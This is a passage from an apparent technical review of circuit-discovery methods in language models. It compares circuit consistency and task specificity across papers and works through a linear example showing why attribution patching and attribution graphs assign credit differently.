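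### When one task is really several

Some variation between prompts may be real. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, divided addition problems for Gemma-2-2B into 64 groups by the number of digits in each number, from one to eight. He scored every edge for each group and compared the rankings, which avoids the cut-off problem. When he linked groups whose rankings had a correlation of at least 0.6, they formed roughly five families, including one where the first number was longer, one where the second was longer, and one where both had the same length. With a threshold of 0.4, all 64 groups formed a single family.

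The differences seem to matter, because swapping the two lengths changed the model's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points in some cases, even though it doesn't change the sum. An average circuit for "addition" would mix these families, and its edges would depend on how many problems from each family were in the sample.

### Finding a circuit without a contrast prompt

*Beyond Patching* tries to reduce the dependence on wording and on the contrast. Its method, Spectral Circuit Analysis, takes 100 examples of a task and five rewordings of each. For each example, it averages the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights over the rewordings. It then uses singular value decomposition to find the few directions that account for most of the gradients across examples, treating each layer's attention heads and its MLP separately. A head scores highly if it has a large share of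 those directions and the gradients in its layer point the same way from one example to the next.

In GPT-2 small, the resulting rankings did about as well as edge attribution patching and EAP-IG on six tasks, and somewhat better on four of them when the circuit had ten heads or fewer. On the name task, the ten highest-ranked heads all belonged to the 26-head circuit that researchers had worked out by hand. The search didn't use contrast prompts, but the evaluation still did.

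The evidence for consistency is less direct. The paper divides the average distance between gradients for rewordings of one example by the average distance between gradients for different examples. This ratio ranged from 0.13 on a subject-verb agreement task to 0.81 on a task about coloured objects, and was 0.57 on the task about names. Rewording changed the gradients less than switching examples did, though on some tasks not much less. Because the ratios only compare gradients, which are the method's input, they don't show whether two sets of rewordings would produce the same circuit.

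### Is the circuit specific to its task?

A circuit could be stable because every task depends on the same parts of the model. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) measured both consistency and specificity in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, using six tasks: addition, true-or-false logic, names, multiple-choice questions about colours, and easy and hard science questions.

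For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they listed the 10% of units with the highest scores. The task's circuit consisted of the units that appeared on at least half of these lists. They measured consistency as reuse, the share of each prompt's list that belonged to the circuit. If 17 of the 20 units on a list are in the circuit, its reuse is 85%. Units chosen at random would almost never appear on half the lists, so reuse by chance would be close to zero.

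Specificity was measured by setting a circuit's activations to zero and recording the loss of accuracy. If removing the addition circuit lowers addition accuracy by 60 points, and removing the other tasks' circuits lowers it by an average of 55, the specificity gap is 5 points.

| Units | Method | Median reuse | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| heads and MLPs | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
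| heads and MLPs | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and MLPs were consistent across prompts, but removing another task's circuit hurt performance on a task almost as much as removing that task's own circuit. Few neurons recurred from prompt to prompt, but the ones that did mattered mainly to their own task, except in the name task, where removing them left accuracy unchanged. Replacing activations with averages instead of zeros led to the same conclusions.

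The choice of unit explains some of this. Gemma-2-2B has 208 heads and 26 MLPs, so a circuit made of the top 10% has about 23 components. In EAP-IG's circuits for the two Gemma models, more than 90% of the components were MLPs. Circuits for different tasks were therefore almost bound to overlap, and a model without most of its MLPs would do badly on any task. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components were in all six circuits, of which 14 were MLPs and three were heads. One of those heads mainly attended to the start of the text.

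Li and Subramani also looked at components that belonged to one task's circuit but not to another's. Only the addition components were clearly specific to their task. Removing them eliminated 95% of the model's accuracy on addition and 25% of its accuracy on the other tasks.

Smaller models may still contain specialised heads. *Beyond Patching* found nine heads in the first three layers of GPT-2 small that contributed to the right answer on all 12 of its tasks, and six later heads that did so only on the name task. Zeroing a name circuit that included both groups would harm performance on every task, even though the later heads are specific to names.

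Li and Subramani repeated the experiment with sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B. The features didn't combine the advantages of the two kinds of unit. Their average specificity gap was 28.3% of the model's original accuracy, compared with 29.7% for neurons, and they were only slightly more consistent. Feature splitting would produce this pattern, because different prompts would use different narrow features for the same concept. Grouping related features before counting might therefore raise consistency.

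Circuits differed more between the two methods than between tasks. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56 for heads and MLPs, while the circuits from EAP-IG and RelP for the same task had an index of only 0.23. EAP-IG's circuits also mattered more to accuracy. Removing them lowered accuracy more than removing a random set of similar components did, by an average of 56% of the original accuracy. For RelP's circuits, the difference was 11%.

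Some of the disagreement between RelP and EAP-IG may come from measuring different effects. Li and Subramani took RelP's gradients on the contrast prompt, so its scores estimate the effect of putting original activations into the contrast run. EAP-IG averages over blends of the two prompts. As with the logic gates in the first section, a component can matter in one direction and not in the other.

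### Why attribution patching and attribution graphs can disagree

Attribution patching and attribution graphs measure different things. Attribution patching estimates the total effect on the metric, through all later paths, of changing a feature's activation to its value on a contrast prompt. (Méloux and colleagues call this an indirect effect because they consider the prompt's effect on the output, which passes through the feature.) An edge in an attribution graph gives a feature's direct effect on another node on one prompt, without a contrast prompt.

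Suppose the metric is the logit for "Mary", and five features are involved:

- n is active whenever a name should come next.
- g raises the logit by 1 per unit and also lowers h by 1 per unit.
- h gets 5 units from another feature, minus whatever g takes away.
- e affects the logit only through k, which is always twice as large as e.
- The logit is n + g + h + k.

| Feature | Original prompt | Contrast prompt | Direct edge to the logit | Attribution patching score |
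|---|---|---|---|---|
| n | 4 | 4 | +4 | 0 |
| g | 2 | 0 | +2 | 0 |
| h | 3 | 5 | +3 | +2 |
| e | 3 | 0 | 0 | −6 |
| k | 6 | 0 | +6 | −6 |

Everything here is linear, so both columns of credit are exact. A negative score means the feature's original value supported "Mary". The direct edges add up to 15, the logit on the original prompt.

The two methods agree about k but disagree about almost everything else. Patching gives feature n no score because n is the same on both prompts, though it supplies 4 of the 15 units. Patching g removes 2 units directly but adds 2 back through h. Feature h has a positive edge, but patching it raises the logit because h is more active on the contrast prompt. Feature e has no direct edge, but patching it shows that it is responsible for all 6 units that arrive through k.

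Including the graph's longer paths narrows the gap. The measure of indirect influence gives e a score of 0.40, the same as k. But n still gets 0.27. And g gets 0.19, because the measure uses absolute values, so g's two opposite effects can't cancel.

Replacing activations with zero in attribution patching removes the difference that comes from the contrast. Features n and h then score −4 and −3, the same as their direct edges but with the opposite sign. The scores for e and g don't change, because their difference comes from comparing total effects with direct effects.

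In real models, the graph's frozen attention and any differences between the replacement model and the original can add to the disagreement.

Published results are hard to compare, as the Greater-Than task in GPT-2 small shows. Syed and colleagues used attribution patching to find edges between heads and MLPs, while Goodfire used an attribution graph to find transcoder features. If both credit layer 8, they may be describing the same computation or two unrelated ones in that layer. A fair comparison would score the same features on the same prompts with both methods, then actually patch the features whose scores differ. In the example above, patching g would leave the logit at 15, as attribution patching predicts. Patching g with h held fixed would lower the logit by 2, as the direct edge predicts.
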